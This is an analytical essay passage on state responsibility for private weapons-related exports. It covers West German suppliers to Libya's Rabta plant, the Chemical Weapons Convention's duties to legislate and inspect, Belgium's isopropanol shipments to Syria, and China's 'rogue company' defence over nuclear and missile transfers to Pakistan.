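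On 18 May 1988 the American embassy gave the foreign ministry an informal note that named Imhausen as a supplier. The note also accused a Bavarian company, Intec, of helping Libya turn transport aircraft into tankers for refuelling bombers in flight. The finance ministry, which ran the customs service, ordered an audit of Intec within three weeks. It held off auditing Imhausen because the Americans had not specified what goods the company supplied or linked them to weapons. Yet the government explained in an annex to the Deutscher Bundestag report that, under West German rules, customs officials did not need to suspect an offence before auditing an exporter.

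In July 1988 an allied intelligence service named IBI, Pen Tsao and Imhausen together, and customs investigators began covert inquiries. Chancellor Helmut Kohl first heard of Imhausen's possible role on 20 October. On 15 November, in Washington, the CIA director briefed him and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher. Three days later Kohl told West Germany's federal security council that a considerable part of the equipment at Rabta was said to be German, and that new laws would be needed if the existing ones were not enough.

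The affair reached the front page of the New York Times on 1 January 1989. The government repeatedly said it knew of no West German help for the plant, even as it ordered several firms to stop dealing with Libya (Los Angeles Times, *W. Germans Tighten Export Controls, Plan Penalties* (1989)). In a resolution passed on 18 January, the Bundestag regretted the government's "contradictory and incomplete" information and demanded a written report by 15 February.

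### The government's defence and its critics

In that report the government accepted that Libya had intended Rabta for chemical weapons from the beginning, but denied that any federal office had ever supported the project or silently tolerated exports to it. It argued that only the intelligence of July 1988 had been concrete enough for investigators to act on, and that everything before that had been extremely vague. It also defended its public statements, saying that a government should not expose citizens to prejudgment on mere suspicion and that open comment could have compromised a covert inquiry.

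These reasons would justify saying little, but not claiming to know nothing seven weeks after the head of the CIA had named Imhausen to the chancellor. "Extremely vague" is also a poor description of the Moscow message, which named the company, its owner, the Hong Kong contract and the suspected destination three years before July 1988.

The government's account of the law was better founded. Auditors finally arrived at Imhausen on 2 January 1989 and reported that the firm had sold know-how to Hong Kong, which required no licence. They found no sign that it had exported plant parts or that the know-how had gone on to Libya. Customs investigators learned that a control unit had also gone to Hong Kong, but an exporter could lawfully have sent it straight to Libya. German engineers could also legally work on gas plants abroad. The government added that the United States did not require licences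 for most exports of such plants either. US Secretary of State George Shultz had acknowledged in a November 1988 letter that legal obstacles hindered stronger German measures.

Helms replied that Bonn "knew a lot and they knew it early". He counted 24 BND reports on Libyan chemical weapons between April 1980 and January 1989, as well as seven American diplomatic notes. Many of the reports concerned Libya's ambitions and mentioned no German firm, which weakens his case. Helms also dated the Moscow message a year too early and credited Salzgitter with 45 engineers on the project. He was more persuasive on the foreign ministry, where nobody told Genscher about the American note of May 1988 until January 1989. Helms inferred that officials knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. The delay is consistent with that, but also with carelessness.

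Short staffing may explain West Germany's weak export enforcement as much as motive does. West German companies sent out about 15 million export consignments a year, and the customs service had 1,930 officers to check them, or nearly 8,000 consignments per officer. It also had 105 auditors to inspect company books afterwards.

### The prosecutions

Police and customs searched Imhausen, GfA and the Hamburg office of Pen Tsao on 25 January 1989 and seized about 75 boxes of papers. Authorities arrested Hippenstiel-Imhausen in May and charged him the following March. On 27 June 1990 a Mannheim court convicted him of violating export law and of tax evasion and sentenced him to five years in prison (Los Angeles Times, *W. German Guilty in Libyan Plant Case* (1990)). JTA's *West German Gets Five Year Sentence for Helping Libya with Chemical Plant* reported that the export offence included sending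 chemicals and equipment to Libya, so the auditors of January 1989 had missed both the shipments and the intent behind them.

Accounts differ on what he admitted. JTA reported that he would not say whether he had known the plant's purpose. Time reported that he had realised this soon after accepting the contract, and quoted the judge telling him he had "knowingly delivered" an installation suitable for making poison gas.

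The sentence was heavy for its time, because export law was weak. When the goods left, an illegal export carried at most three years in prison, and it was a crime only if it had actually harmed the country's security, the peaceful coexistence of nations or West Germany's foreign relations. The foreign ministry therefore had to certify that the exports to Libya had seriously disturbed foreign relations. It did so on 19 January 1989, and was able to partly because the Americans were so angry. The tax charge probably helped the court reach five years.

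Three more Germans were sentenced in 1991. Friedrich Schoeffel, a 68-year-old engineer who had helped design the plant, got 14 months, and another designer got a suspended term of 10 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*. Eugen Lang, an Imhausen executive, brought a cheque for 225,000 marks to court, saying that it was his bonus from Rabta and that he was giving it away (JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas*).

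### Whether West Germany broke an international duty

An accuser would have struggled to name an international rule that West Germany itself had broken. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their manufacture. In the 1980s no treaty in force prohibited countries from making them or required governments to stop their companies from building poison gas plants abroad. Diplomats were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which later imposed both obligations.

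Unlike other countries, however, West Germany had renounced the manufacture of chemical weapons on its territory and accepted inspections of its chemical industry. It did so under the 1954 agreements that brought it into the Western European Union, a defence alliance. In its 1989 report the government described this more broadly, as a binding renunciation of production, transfer and use. Drawings and a control unit are not chemical weapons, and the gas was to be made in Libya, though a critic could have based an argument on the word "transfer". The United States, which complained the loudest, was not a party to the Western European Union treaty and could not have invoked it.

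State ownership of Salzgitter would not have changed the result. The finance ministry had a representative on the subsidiary's supervisory board, but a board seat does not amount to effective control, and the ministry found no mention of Libya when it searched its files.

Iran had a better argument over Samarra than anyone had over Rabta, because it was the victim of an unlawful use of gas. It might have argued under the *Corfu Channel* principle that West Germany had knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to Iran's rights. But Iraq dropped the bombs, and the sale of a reactor vessel was several steps removed from the attack. Bonn could also have answered that it had tightened its controls within five months of the UN findings. The members who wanted a committee of inquiry mentioned reports that German firms had also helped Iraq produce biological weapons. Proof of this would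 have mattered more in law, because West Germany had joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1983.

If a duty of diligence had existed, Bonn's main defence, that the law did not cover know-how, would have been weak. The *Alabama* arbitrators had rejected a similar plea from Britain that its legal powers were insufficient. In 1989 the West German government wrote that its authorities had acted within the law, but conceded that the law was inadequate.

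Washington used intelligence briefings and publicity instead of making a legal claim. After a fire at Rabta in March 1990, Libya accused West German intelligence of involvement and retaliated by stopping payments to West German firms, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported.

### The reforms of 1989 to 1992

The cabinet approved a package of changes on 15 February 1989, the day it sent its report to parliament. It proposed to:

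- make an illegal export a crime if it merely endangered security or foreign relations, and raise the maximum sentence from three years to five;
- ban Germans from helping to make biological or chemical weapons anywhere in the world, with a sentence of two to 15 years;
- require licences for know-how and plant drawings going to any country outside the OECD, the club of mainly Western industrial economies, and for trade in sensitive goods that never touched German soil;
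- make companies report their dealings in sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical goods, and let customs and the licensing office share data.

The scandal also revived a 1984 European proposal that governments had failed to adopt. On 20 February 1989 the European Community's foreign ministers agreed to control exports of eight chemicals used to make poison gas, although Britain already controlled all eight, as a minister told the House of Commons (Hansard 1989).

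Over the next three years, Bonn also required companies that wanted licences for sensitive goods to name a board member or senior manager as personally responsible for exports. It introduced catch-all controls, which require a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are meant for certain weapons projects. In 1992 a separate Federal Export Office took over licensing from the economics office, which had handled it among many other tasks.

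Some of these measures would have caught the Rabta deal. Hong Kong was outside the OECD, so Imhausen would have needed a licence for the know-how it sold to Pen Tsao. Making a manager personally responsible would have done little at Imhausen, because the manager in charge organised the deception. It might have worked better at Salzgitter, where a director who risked prison would have had a reason to ask who the customer in Hong Kong was. The catch-all rule depends on what the exporter knows, so it would not have covered employees who really did fail to notice the word "rabta".

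There is little evidence that the reforms worked. During the 1990s, while Libya was under a UN arms embargo, Berge Aris Balanian and two German businessmen supplied it with equipment for chemical weapons, including a mechanism for producing poison gas. The two businessmen went to jail in 1997. Balanian fled to Lebanon, returned in 2006 and received a two-year suspended sentence (DW, *German Sentenced Over Libyan Weapons Deal*, 2008). In 2001 a Stuttgart court sentenced an engineer, Roland Franz Berger, to two and a half years for helping to equip a Libyan chemical weapons plant (Mail & Guardian, *German Jailed for Building Weapons Plant in Libya*, 2001). German engineers also worked for the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan.

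These cases show that determined suppliers could still get round the controls, but also that prosecutors now pursued them and won. By then, the UN embargo also obliged Germany to stop such suppliers. Convictions do not show how many illegal sales the new rules prevented or how many went unnoticed. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, so any later improvement is harder to credit to the German reforms alone.

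## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its reach into private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. It closed the main legal gap behind the German-supplied plants at Samarra and Rabta by requiring each party to ban private firms from chemical weapons work, as well as to give up such work itself. The convention now has 193 parties, and the only UN members outside it are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

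Under Article I, no party may develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else do so. Article II defines the weapons mainly by purpose. A poisonous chemical, or a precursor (an ingredient that reacts to make one), counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and amount fit that purpose. A substance can therefore be a chemical weapon even if it is not on any list. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the convention. Its head applied this rule in March 2026, after five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin. He told member states that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people falls under the convention (OPCW, *Opening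 Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

A company that supplies a reactor vessel or a set of drawings, knowing that the customer wants to make nerve gas, is assisting a forbidden activity, even though neither item is a chemical weapon under this definition. The ban on assistance would have covered Imhausen's sale of know-how for Rabta.

### Article VII: the duty to legislate

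Article I binds only governments. Article VII extends its bans to everyone else, in three steps that the OPCW's *Article VII* reproduces in full.

Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids a state to do. It must also enact "penal legislation" against such conduct. The rule applies regardless of nationality, so a foreign firm's laboratory falls under the law of the country where it is located. According to the US government's article-by-article analysis, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the rule also covers ships and aircraft flying the state's flag, and the negotiators understood "penal" to include civil and administrative penalties as well as criminal ones. A country that punished nerve gas production with a fine might therefore comply with the letter of the clause.

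A party must also not permit forbidden activity in any place under its control, including territory it holds without lawful jurisdiction, such as land its army occupies. Article VII does not require the state to enact penal legislation for such places, but the state may not let anyone make chemical weapons there.

Finally, a party must extend its penal law to its own nationals abroad. The West German government had proposed a ban of this kind after Rabta. The convention's duty covers only "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. The American analysis describes the wording as a compromise between governments that wanted the convention to apply abroad and those that did not, partly because a company's nationality is easier to dispute than a person's.

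A company could exploit this limit by doing the work through a foreign subsidiary. If the subsidiary is in another party's territory, that country must ban the work. If it is in a country outside the convention, no state has a treaty duty to prosecute the subsidiary itself, although the home state must still punish its own citizens who work there and anyone who helps from its territory.

### Article VI: declarations and inspections

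A ban on secret gas production has little effect unless someone inspects the factories. Article VI(2) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to adopt "the necessary measures to ensure" that toxic chemicals and their precursors are made, transferred and used on its territory only for permitted purposes. The same article, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Article VI*, also requires governments to submit private plants to international checks.

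The checks depend on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons agents and close precursors with little or no commercial use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses but pose a significant risk. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* notes that Schedule 3 chemicals are often produced in large quantities for industry. A further category covers plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals but could switch to scheduled ones. A site generally qualifies if each year it makes more than 200 tonnes of these unscheduled chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, the elements most common in chemical weapons. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

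Companies report to their government, which sends declarations to the OPCW every year. Three governments missed the October 2025 deadline for declaring the activities planned at their Schedule 1 facilities for 2026, according to a note by the OPCW (2026). Inspectors visit a selection of plants and compare what they find with the declarations.

In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, 130 of them at plants that make unscheduled chemicals, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. It planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. States have declared several thousand plants, so inspectors visit only a minority of them in any given year.

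Since 2000, the convention has also barred parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. Thiodiglycol, the mustard gas ingredient in the Rabta affair, is on Schedule 2, so a party may no longer let a firm ship it to those countries. Firms can still ship Schedule 3 chemicals to one of them if its government certifies how the buyer will use them.

### When a firm offends and when the law is missing

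If a company secretly makes a nerve agent in a country with sound laws, an accuser has to identify a necessary measure that the government failed to take, such as following up a customs warning, much as under the Biological Weapons Convention. This duty comes from Article VI(2), which is ambiguous because "ensure" suggests a guarantee of the result, while "necessary measures" suggests a duty of effort. The second reading fits the rest of the text better, since the drafters would have had little reason to specify which laws governments must pass if governments had to guarantee the result.

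Each party to the Convention must destroy chemical weapons and the plants that make them anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, regardless of who owns them. This is an obligation of result, so a government that was not at fault for a company's crime would still be in breach if it found the plant and left it standing.

A state that has not enacted the required legislation has breached Article VII, whether or not any firm does something the Convention prohibits. The clause "in accordance with its constitutional processes" allows time for a parliament to act, but it hardly excuses a state that has done nothing for twenty years.

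The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) sorts parties to the Convention by whether their laws contain a minimum set of measures, including bans, penalties, controls on chemical transfers and jurisdiction over nationals abroad. At 31 July 2025, 130 of the 193 parties reported the full set, 36 reported part of it, and 27 had not reported any implementing law. Governments supply this information themselves, and only 9 of those 27 had answered that year's request for it, so some may have laws they have not reported. Reporting the full set also does not show that a government enforces it.

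When a member state has not passed the laws the convention requires, the OPCW usually offers help. Its lawyers review drafts, and it pairs experienced governments with inexperienced ones and invites decision makers to The Hague. Article XII also allows the member states to restrict or suspend the rights of a party that ignores a request to correct its conduct. They did this to Syria in 2021 over its use of chemical weapons. They have not treated a failure to legislate as seriously, so governments risk little by it, although it is a clear breach of the convention.

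### The Antwerp case

In February 2019 a criminal court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies of exporting isopropanol to Syria without a licence. Isopropanol, or rubbing alcohol, is used in disinfectants and paint products. It is also one of the last ingredients that go into sarin, the nerve agent that killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017.

Bellingcat's *Belgium Illegally Shipped 96 Tonnes of Sarin Precursor to Syria* (2018), drawing on information from the court, reports that AAE Chemie Trading, a wholesaler in Kalmthout, supplied the isopropanol, Danmar Logistics arranged transport, and Anex Customs handled paperwork until it went bankrupt in 2017. The shipments ran from May 2014 to December 2016, starting in the same spring that international inspectors confirmed the destruction of Syria's declared stock of isopropanol.

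The Belgian magazine Knack broke the story with the Syrian Archive, a group that documents the war, and counted 168 tonnes. According to Middle East Eye's *Belgian firms face prosecution selling Assad nerve gas precursor*, that total covered Lebanon as well as Syria, in 24 shipments that also included methanol and the solvent dichloromethane. The court summons put the amount that went to Syria at 96 tonnes (RNZ, 2018).

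The European Union added isopropanol to its list of controlled exports to Syria in July 2013. WorldECR's *Belgian companies prosecuted for unlicensed chemical exports to Syria* (2018) describes the measure as a ban, but Belgian customs charged the firms with exporting without a licence (Euronews' *Three Belgian companies summoned in court for chemicals exports to Syria* (2018)). The firms said that they had acted in good faith and had not known of the licence rule, and alleged that customs officials knew about the exports. AAE said it had traded with private partners in Syria for 20 years.

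The fullest account of the sentences is Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019), a law firm's short note relaying a press report. The court fined AAE €346,443, of which €50,000 was payable and the rest conditional. It fined Anex €500,000, with €100,000 payable. The note gives Danmar's fine as €75,000, with €50,000 payable, but its sentence on this is garbled. AAE's manager received a suspended sentence of four months, and a manager of the two handling firms received 12 months in custody. ARK News' *Belgian court trials three companies provided the Assad regime with chemicals* (2019) reported €750,000 in damages, which does not match these figures.

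The court punished a licensing offence, so it did not need to find that anyone had made sarin from the cargo, and no public evidence shows that anyone did. The French government said in 2017 that Syria had been trying to acquire isopropanol since 2014. That makes it a serious possibility that the cargo was used for sarin, but it does not prove where the drums went.

### What Belgium owed

The shipments were illegal when they left Belgium, unlike those from West Germany in the 1980s, and Belgian customs successfully prosecuted the exporters. The case against Belgium under Article VII is therefore weak.

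Article VI(2) required Belgium to take the necessary measures to ensure that isopropanol was transferred only for peaceful purposes, because the chemical is a precursor of sarin, even though it is on none of the three schedules. The OPCW's inspections could not have stopped the trade, since they check plants that make chemicals, whereas the three Belgian firms bought, documented and moved them. Only export control could have stopped it, and Belgian customs let it continue for more than two years after the EU required licences. The Belgian inquiry appears to have started with the Dutch authorities, according to a press report reposted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Belgian firms prosecuted over Syria chemical exports*. Belgium's finance minister, Johan Van Overtveldt, called it "a shock" to learn of a possible link to chemical weapons (*Belgium probing if chemical was illegally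 exported to Syria*).

The firms' allegation about customs would matter more for Belgium's responsibility than for their own guilt. If customs officers saw "isopropanol" and "Syria" on the export papers and cleared the goods anyway, Belgium could not claim ignorance under the *Corfu Channel* standard. If the papers concealed the contents or the destination, Belgium's failure would be easier to excuse. The trial reports do not show which happened.

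Anyone accusing Belgium would still have to show that the buyers intended to make weapons. If they made paint, Belgium failed to enforce an EU regulation, which is a matter between Belgium and the EU, but nobody used Belgian territory to breach the Chemical Weapons Convention. No government appears to have made a claim against Belgium, and Syria, which received the chemicals, was the least likely to do so.

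### American limits on inspection

When Congress opened the American chemical industry to international inspection, it added two restrictions that the convention does not contain. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. It also forbids sending samples that inspectors collect in the country to a laboratory abroad. The Senate had already made the sample rule a condition of ratification in 1997, when Jesse Helms, who had criticized Bonn over Rabta, chaired its foreign relations committee and led the opposition to the treaty.

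The president's power under the 1998 act to refuse inspections is difficult to reconcile with Article VI(9), under which each party "shall grant" inspectors access. According to the US government's own analysis, parties must provide access for all routine inspections of the chemical industry. The convention also allows one party to demand a challenge inspection of any site in another, declared or not. The accused government cannot veto the search, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Congress did not breach these duties by giving the president this power, but a president who used it would put the United States in breach, and the 1998 act would be no defence in international law.

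Supporters of the restrictions had real interests to protect, because a sample can reveal a company's process or a defence contractor's research, and some inspectors come from rivals of the United States. American courts cannot control what happens to a sample once it is in a foreign laboratory. The ban does not prevent analysis altogether, because the United States has laboratories approved by the OPCW.

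But the convention already protects such secrets. Inspectors must avoid undue intrusion and follow confidentiality rules, and during a challenge inspection the host government may cover equipment or restrict access to sensitive rooms while offering other evidence of compliance. A president who could refuse outright would have less reason to use these compromises. Critics also warned that other governments would copy the exemptions, so that American inspectors abroad would rely on the suspected state's own analysis of samples.

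The critics have the better argument on refusal, because a government hiding a weapons programme could invoke national security just as easily as an honest one. The sample rule is easier to defend for routine visits, where inspectors can answer most questions on site, than for a challenge inspection, where the accuser has little reason to trust the host's laboratories. A similar treaty for AI developers would meet the same objections, since their trade secrets are at least as valuable as those of chemical firms.

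## China's "rogue company" defence, 1991 to 2002

In December 1994 the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets for $70,000. The buyer was the A.Q. Khan Research Laboratory at Kahuta, which enriched uranium in gas centrifuges outside any international inspection. Ring magnets of this kind go into the bearing at the top of a centrifuge's spinning cylinder. The date and price come from an account published by the Hoover Institution and written by the reporter who broke the story in the Washington Times on 5 February 1996. The Congressional Record reprints his first article in *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan* (1996). *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2004), a report for the US Congress, identifies the seller and its parent company.

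When the United States protested, Chinese officials said that the central authorities had not known about the deal. This is the rogue-company defence, in which a government claims that it is not to blame because a firm acted without its knowledge. West Germany had said much the same about Imhausen, a private firm, but China was talking about a company it owned, and the United States accepted the claim.

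### The test of wilful aid

Beijing's ignorance mattered because of the wording of an American statute, the charter of the Export-Import Bank. The bank is a US government agency that lends to foreign buyers of American goods and insures the loans. It may not support exports to any country that the Secretary of State finds to have "willfully" helped a non-nuclear state acquire a nuclear explosive or uninspected bomb material. The rule covers aid given after 29 June 1994, so the magnets fell within it by a few months. The president can lift the ban in the national interest, but must notify Congress 45 days beforehand.

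The penalty would have been far out of proportion to a $70,000 sale. Westinghouse had deals pending with the seller's parent company, and Boeing also did business in China. At the end of February 1996, Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the bank to suspend new financing for a month while he looked for more information. Einhorn later told Congress, in *Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*, that the hold lasted three months and covered all the bank's loans to China.

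Senior American officials disagreed about the evidence. John Deutch, the CIA director, reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, and Defense Secretary William Perry agreed with him. Officials from the Commerce and Treasury departments and the US Trade Representative replied that there was no solid proof.

On 10 May 1996 the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*, Christopher had concluded that there was ample evidence of a sale by a government-owned company but no proof that senior officials in Beijing knew about it. The newspaper compared the deal to a consent decree, in which a defendant promises to stop doing something without admitting having done it. China would neither confirm nor deny the sale, but its negotiators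 said that any such sale would have been a routine transaction of no interest to top officials.

The next day the Chinese foreign ministry publicly stated China's commitment: "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities" (CNN's *Sanctions averted, China says it upholds nuclear treaty* (1996)). The statement did not mention magnets. John Holum, director of the American arms control agency (ACDA), later told reporters in Beijing that China had confirmed the promise covered them. The agreement contained no enforcement procedure.

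### Why Washington accepted it

The defence had some plausibility. In April 1997 Robert Einhorn of the State Department told a Senate subcommittee that Chinese exports of specialised nuclear equipment, missiles and conventional weapons all seemed to need central approval, but that dual-use exports often did not (Einhorn 1997, *Proliferation*). He said the department had considerable evidence that manufacturers and traders, including state-owned ones, decided on dual-use exports without consulting anyone senior. Chinese industry was growing fast and decentralising, and managers were seeking profits.

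The magnets are hard to classify. Similar ones are used in stereos and windscreen wipers, and those sold were not on the "trigger list" of items that suppliers had agreed to treat as nuclear equipment. Both facts favour Beijing. But Einhorn himself called these magnets "custom-built", and the customer was an enrichment laboratory. A nuclear company that makes parts to fit a centrifuge knows what they are for, even if nobody told the ministry about the sale.

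American officials also overstated their own finding. Einhorn said there was an "insufficient basis to determine" that the central authorities knew of the transfer in advance or approved it. At a press conference in November 1996, a reporter asked Lynn Davis, an undersecretary of state, to defend the finding, since the seller was run out of a ministry under the State Council, China's cabinet. Davis replied that the American side had concluded that the senior leadership "had no knowledge" of the sale (State Department, *Davis 11/5 Press Conference in Beijing*, 1996). This was a much stronger claim than Einhorn's, and the only evidence she offered for it was discussions with the Chinese.

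The administration had other reasons to avoid sanctions. They would have invited retaliation against American companies, and the administration was already threatening China with trade sanctions over pirated software and films. It also wanted to bring into force a 1985 agreement on civilian nuclear trade, which required it to certify that China was not helping other countries to get the bomb. A finding of wilful aid would have made certification nearly impossible, while a public promise from Beijing helped. A speaker at the House International Relations Committee's *U.S. Nonproliferation Policy* hearing called the decision "shocking" and said Chinese officials had orchestrated the sale, though the public evidence for this is thin.

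In October 1996 the Washington Times reported on a CIA paper about a special furnace and diagnostic equipment that the same trading company had allegedly sold to uninspected Pakistani facilities. The CIA apparently judged that the sale "probably" needed senior-level approval. The State Department had not concluded that China had broken its May promise, and did not say whether the sale came before it. Early in 1998 American officials learned that the company was negotiating to supply an Iranian nuclear centre with hundreds of tons of anhydrous hydrogen fluoride, a chemical used in processing uranium, under false documents. Washington protested and Beijing stopped the sale, the Washington Post reported. The Chinese government could therefore restrain the company once it was told who was selling what, which makes its failure to monitor the company more closely after 1996 harder to excuse.

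Congress responded to the 1996 decision by amending the bank's charter that September. The ban now also covers any "person" that "knowingly" gives such aid, and the definition of a person includes a state body operating as a business. The Secretary of State no longer has to prove anything about the leadership's state of mind to penalise the seller. In the charter, Congress urges the Secretary to consult the home government at once, and the company can escape the ban if that government takes "specific and effective actions, including appropriate penalties". A government that blames a rogue company must therefore punish it to spare it from the ban. But the penalty is narrower, because a finding against the seller does not stop the bank from financing exports to the rest of the country.

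### The M-11 missiles

Ignorance was a much less plausible explanation for China's missile shipments to Pakistan. The M-11 is a short-range ballistic missile that can carry a 500-kilogram warhead 300 kilometres. Those figures are the threshold in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), voluntary guidelines on missile exports that the United States, Japan and five other governments announced in 1987. The guidelines put complete missiles of this size in Category I, which members should almost never export, and most components and related equipment in Category II.

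The United States first imposed sanctions over M-11 technology in June 1991, and lifted them in March 1992 after China promised to follow the guidelines. In August 1993 it found that China had again sent M-11 equipment to Pakistan and imposed new sanctions, which blocked some satellite exports. Both times it found only Category II transfers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. It lifted the second sanctions in November 1994, after Christopher and the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, signed a statement that China would not export ground-to-ground missiles of this class.

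By then the missiles had probably arrived. Gordon Oehler, who had run the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, testified in 1998 that China delivered 34 complete M-11s in November 1992, eight months after Washington lifted the first sanctions. The State Department said it had not determined that such a transfer took place. In September 1999 the intelligence agencies publicly confirmed that Pakistan had the missiles, and the department replied that sanctions required a "high standard of evidence". According to one newspaper account, part of the problem was that the missiles were still in their crates at a Pakistani air base. A Senate committee accused the administration of using "bureaucratic maneuvers" to avoid a finding.

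On 21 November 2000, eight years after the delivery, the US administration announced its finding that Chinese entities had sent both Category I and Category II items to Pakistan. It waived the sanctions in the same announcement. In return, China declared that it had no intention of helping any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and promised to publish missile export controls.

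### Counting the company as the government

American missile law contains an answer to the rogue-company defence. It imposes sanctions on a foreign "person" who knowingly transfers missile technology, normally a company or an individual. For countries with non-market economies, however, *Title 22* of the U.S. Code defines the person as all the government's activities relating to missile development or production, and all its activities affecting electronics, space systems and military aircraft. If one Chinese factory knowingly sells missile parts, the penalty applies to all of those sectors, whether or not Beijing knew about the sale.

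Congress enacted the rule in 1990 for countries "where it may be impossible to identify a specific governmental entity", and replaced that phrase in 1991 with the reference to non-market economies. The original wording explains the idea better: in a planned economy an outsider often cannot tell which office gave the order, so the law does not require anyone to identify it. The 1991 version also exempted former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, although their economies were hardly free markets, so the choice of which countries to cover was partly diplomatic.

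The rule had its clearest effect in September 2001, when the Bush administration imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation. The company had reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components in the months after the November 2000 pledge. Because of the broad definition of a person, the sanctions blocked satellite exports to all of China for two years. The Chinese government wanted American satellites, so it now had a reason to check what the company was shipping.

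But the rule did not make sanctions automatic. Once ignorance was no defence, the argument moved to whether the transfer had happened at all. American officials had a motive to set a high standard of proof, because the penalty was broad and American satellite makers would also lose business. The statute's assumption of a single government enterprise also became less accurate as China's economy changed. Einhorn, for example, testified about managers who exported without asking.

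### The search of the Yinhe

American intelligence about Chinese exports was sometimes wrong, and Beijing could cite the case of the container ship *Yinhe*. In the summer of 1993 the United States accused the ship of carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, ingredients for poison gas, to Iran. The Roanoke Times reported Washington's claim that at least 24 containers of the chemicals were on board.

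American diplomats themselves decided to assume that the Chinese government did not know what its companies were shipping, one of them recalled in ADST's oral history *Spy vs Spy* (2018). They first asked the foreign ministry only whether Chinese law allowed such a sale, and the ministry answered the next day that it would be illegal. Ambassador Stapleton Roy then presented the accusation about the ship. This approach gave Beijing an easy way to act against the exporter without admitting anything, and it is a sensible way to open such a conversation.

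China denied the charge. American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe* for weeks while diplomats looked for a Gulf port that would let it dock for inspection. Saudi officials led a search of its 600 or so containers at Dammam, with American experts present, and on 4 September the State Department admitted that the search had found no such chemicals (Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*). Beijing called the United States a "self-styled world cop" and demanded a public apology and compensation (Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*). The state shipping line put its losses at $12.93 million (South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*).

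Hua, a former engineer in China's missile programme, gave a different version a few months later. He told the Stanford University News Service that, according to his sources in China, the chemicals had been on the original loading list but Chinese customs had refused to let them leave. He said Beijing had learned of the plan only by intercepting an American agent's report. If he was right, the American intelligence was good but out of date, and the Chinese government had acted as a diligent government should. His account is second-hand, and nobody appears to have confirmed it.

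The accusation would have been legally awkward even if the containers had held the alleged chemicals, because the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force and China had signed but not ratified it. In 2004, Kan still listed Chinese anger over the *Yinhe* among the obstacles to cooperation on intercepting cargoes. The incident probably also made American officials warier of accusing Beijing on intelligence alone, which may help to explain their caution over the magnets and the M-11s.

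### Chemical suppliers to Iran

On 21 May 1997 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies, five Chinese citizens and a Hong Kong company for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme. The sanctions barred them from selling to the US government or exporting to the United States. The State Department said it had no evidence that the Chinese or Hong Kong governments were involved. The chemical weapons law had no equivalent of the missile rule, which would have extended the sanctions to the Chinese government even without such evidence.

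These sanctions targeted companies and individuals, some of whom carried on. Jiangsu Yongli, one of the two companies, was sanctioned again in June 2001 for supplying Iran, reportedly with a factory to make equipment suited to chemical weapons production. Chen Qingchang, one of the five citizens, was sanctioned again in January 2002. Kan notes that the 2002 measures had no economic effect because those sanctioned had no American contracts to lose.

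China's legal position changed between the 1997 and 2002 sanctions. The transfers behind the 1997 sanctions apparently took place before February 1996, when no chemical weapons treaty bound China. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force on 29 April 1997, and Article VII required China to ban help with chemical weapons programmes. In July 2002 the United States sanctioned eight Chinese entities, some of which it had penalised before, for "knowingly and materially" contributing to Iran's programme. The deliveries reportedly ran from September 2000 to October 2001. China could no longer claim not to know of the repeat offenders, because the United States had already published their names.

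Einhorn had already warned in 1997 that no responsible party to the convention could take a "see no evil, hear no evil" approach to exports. An accuser would still have had to prove what the goods were for, as with the Belgian shipments to Syria.

### The defence under the attribution rules

Beijing was right that state ownership does not by itself make a company's sale an act of the state. No public evidence shows that the government instructed the company to sell the magnets or controlled the sale.

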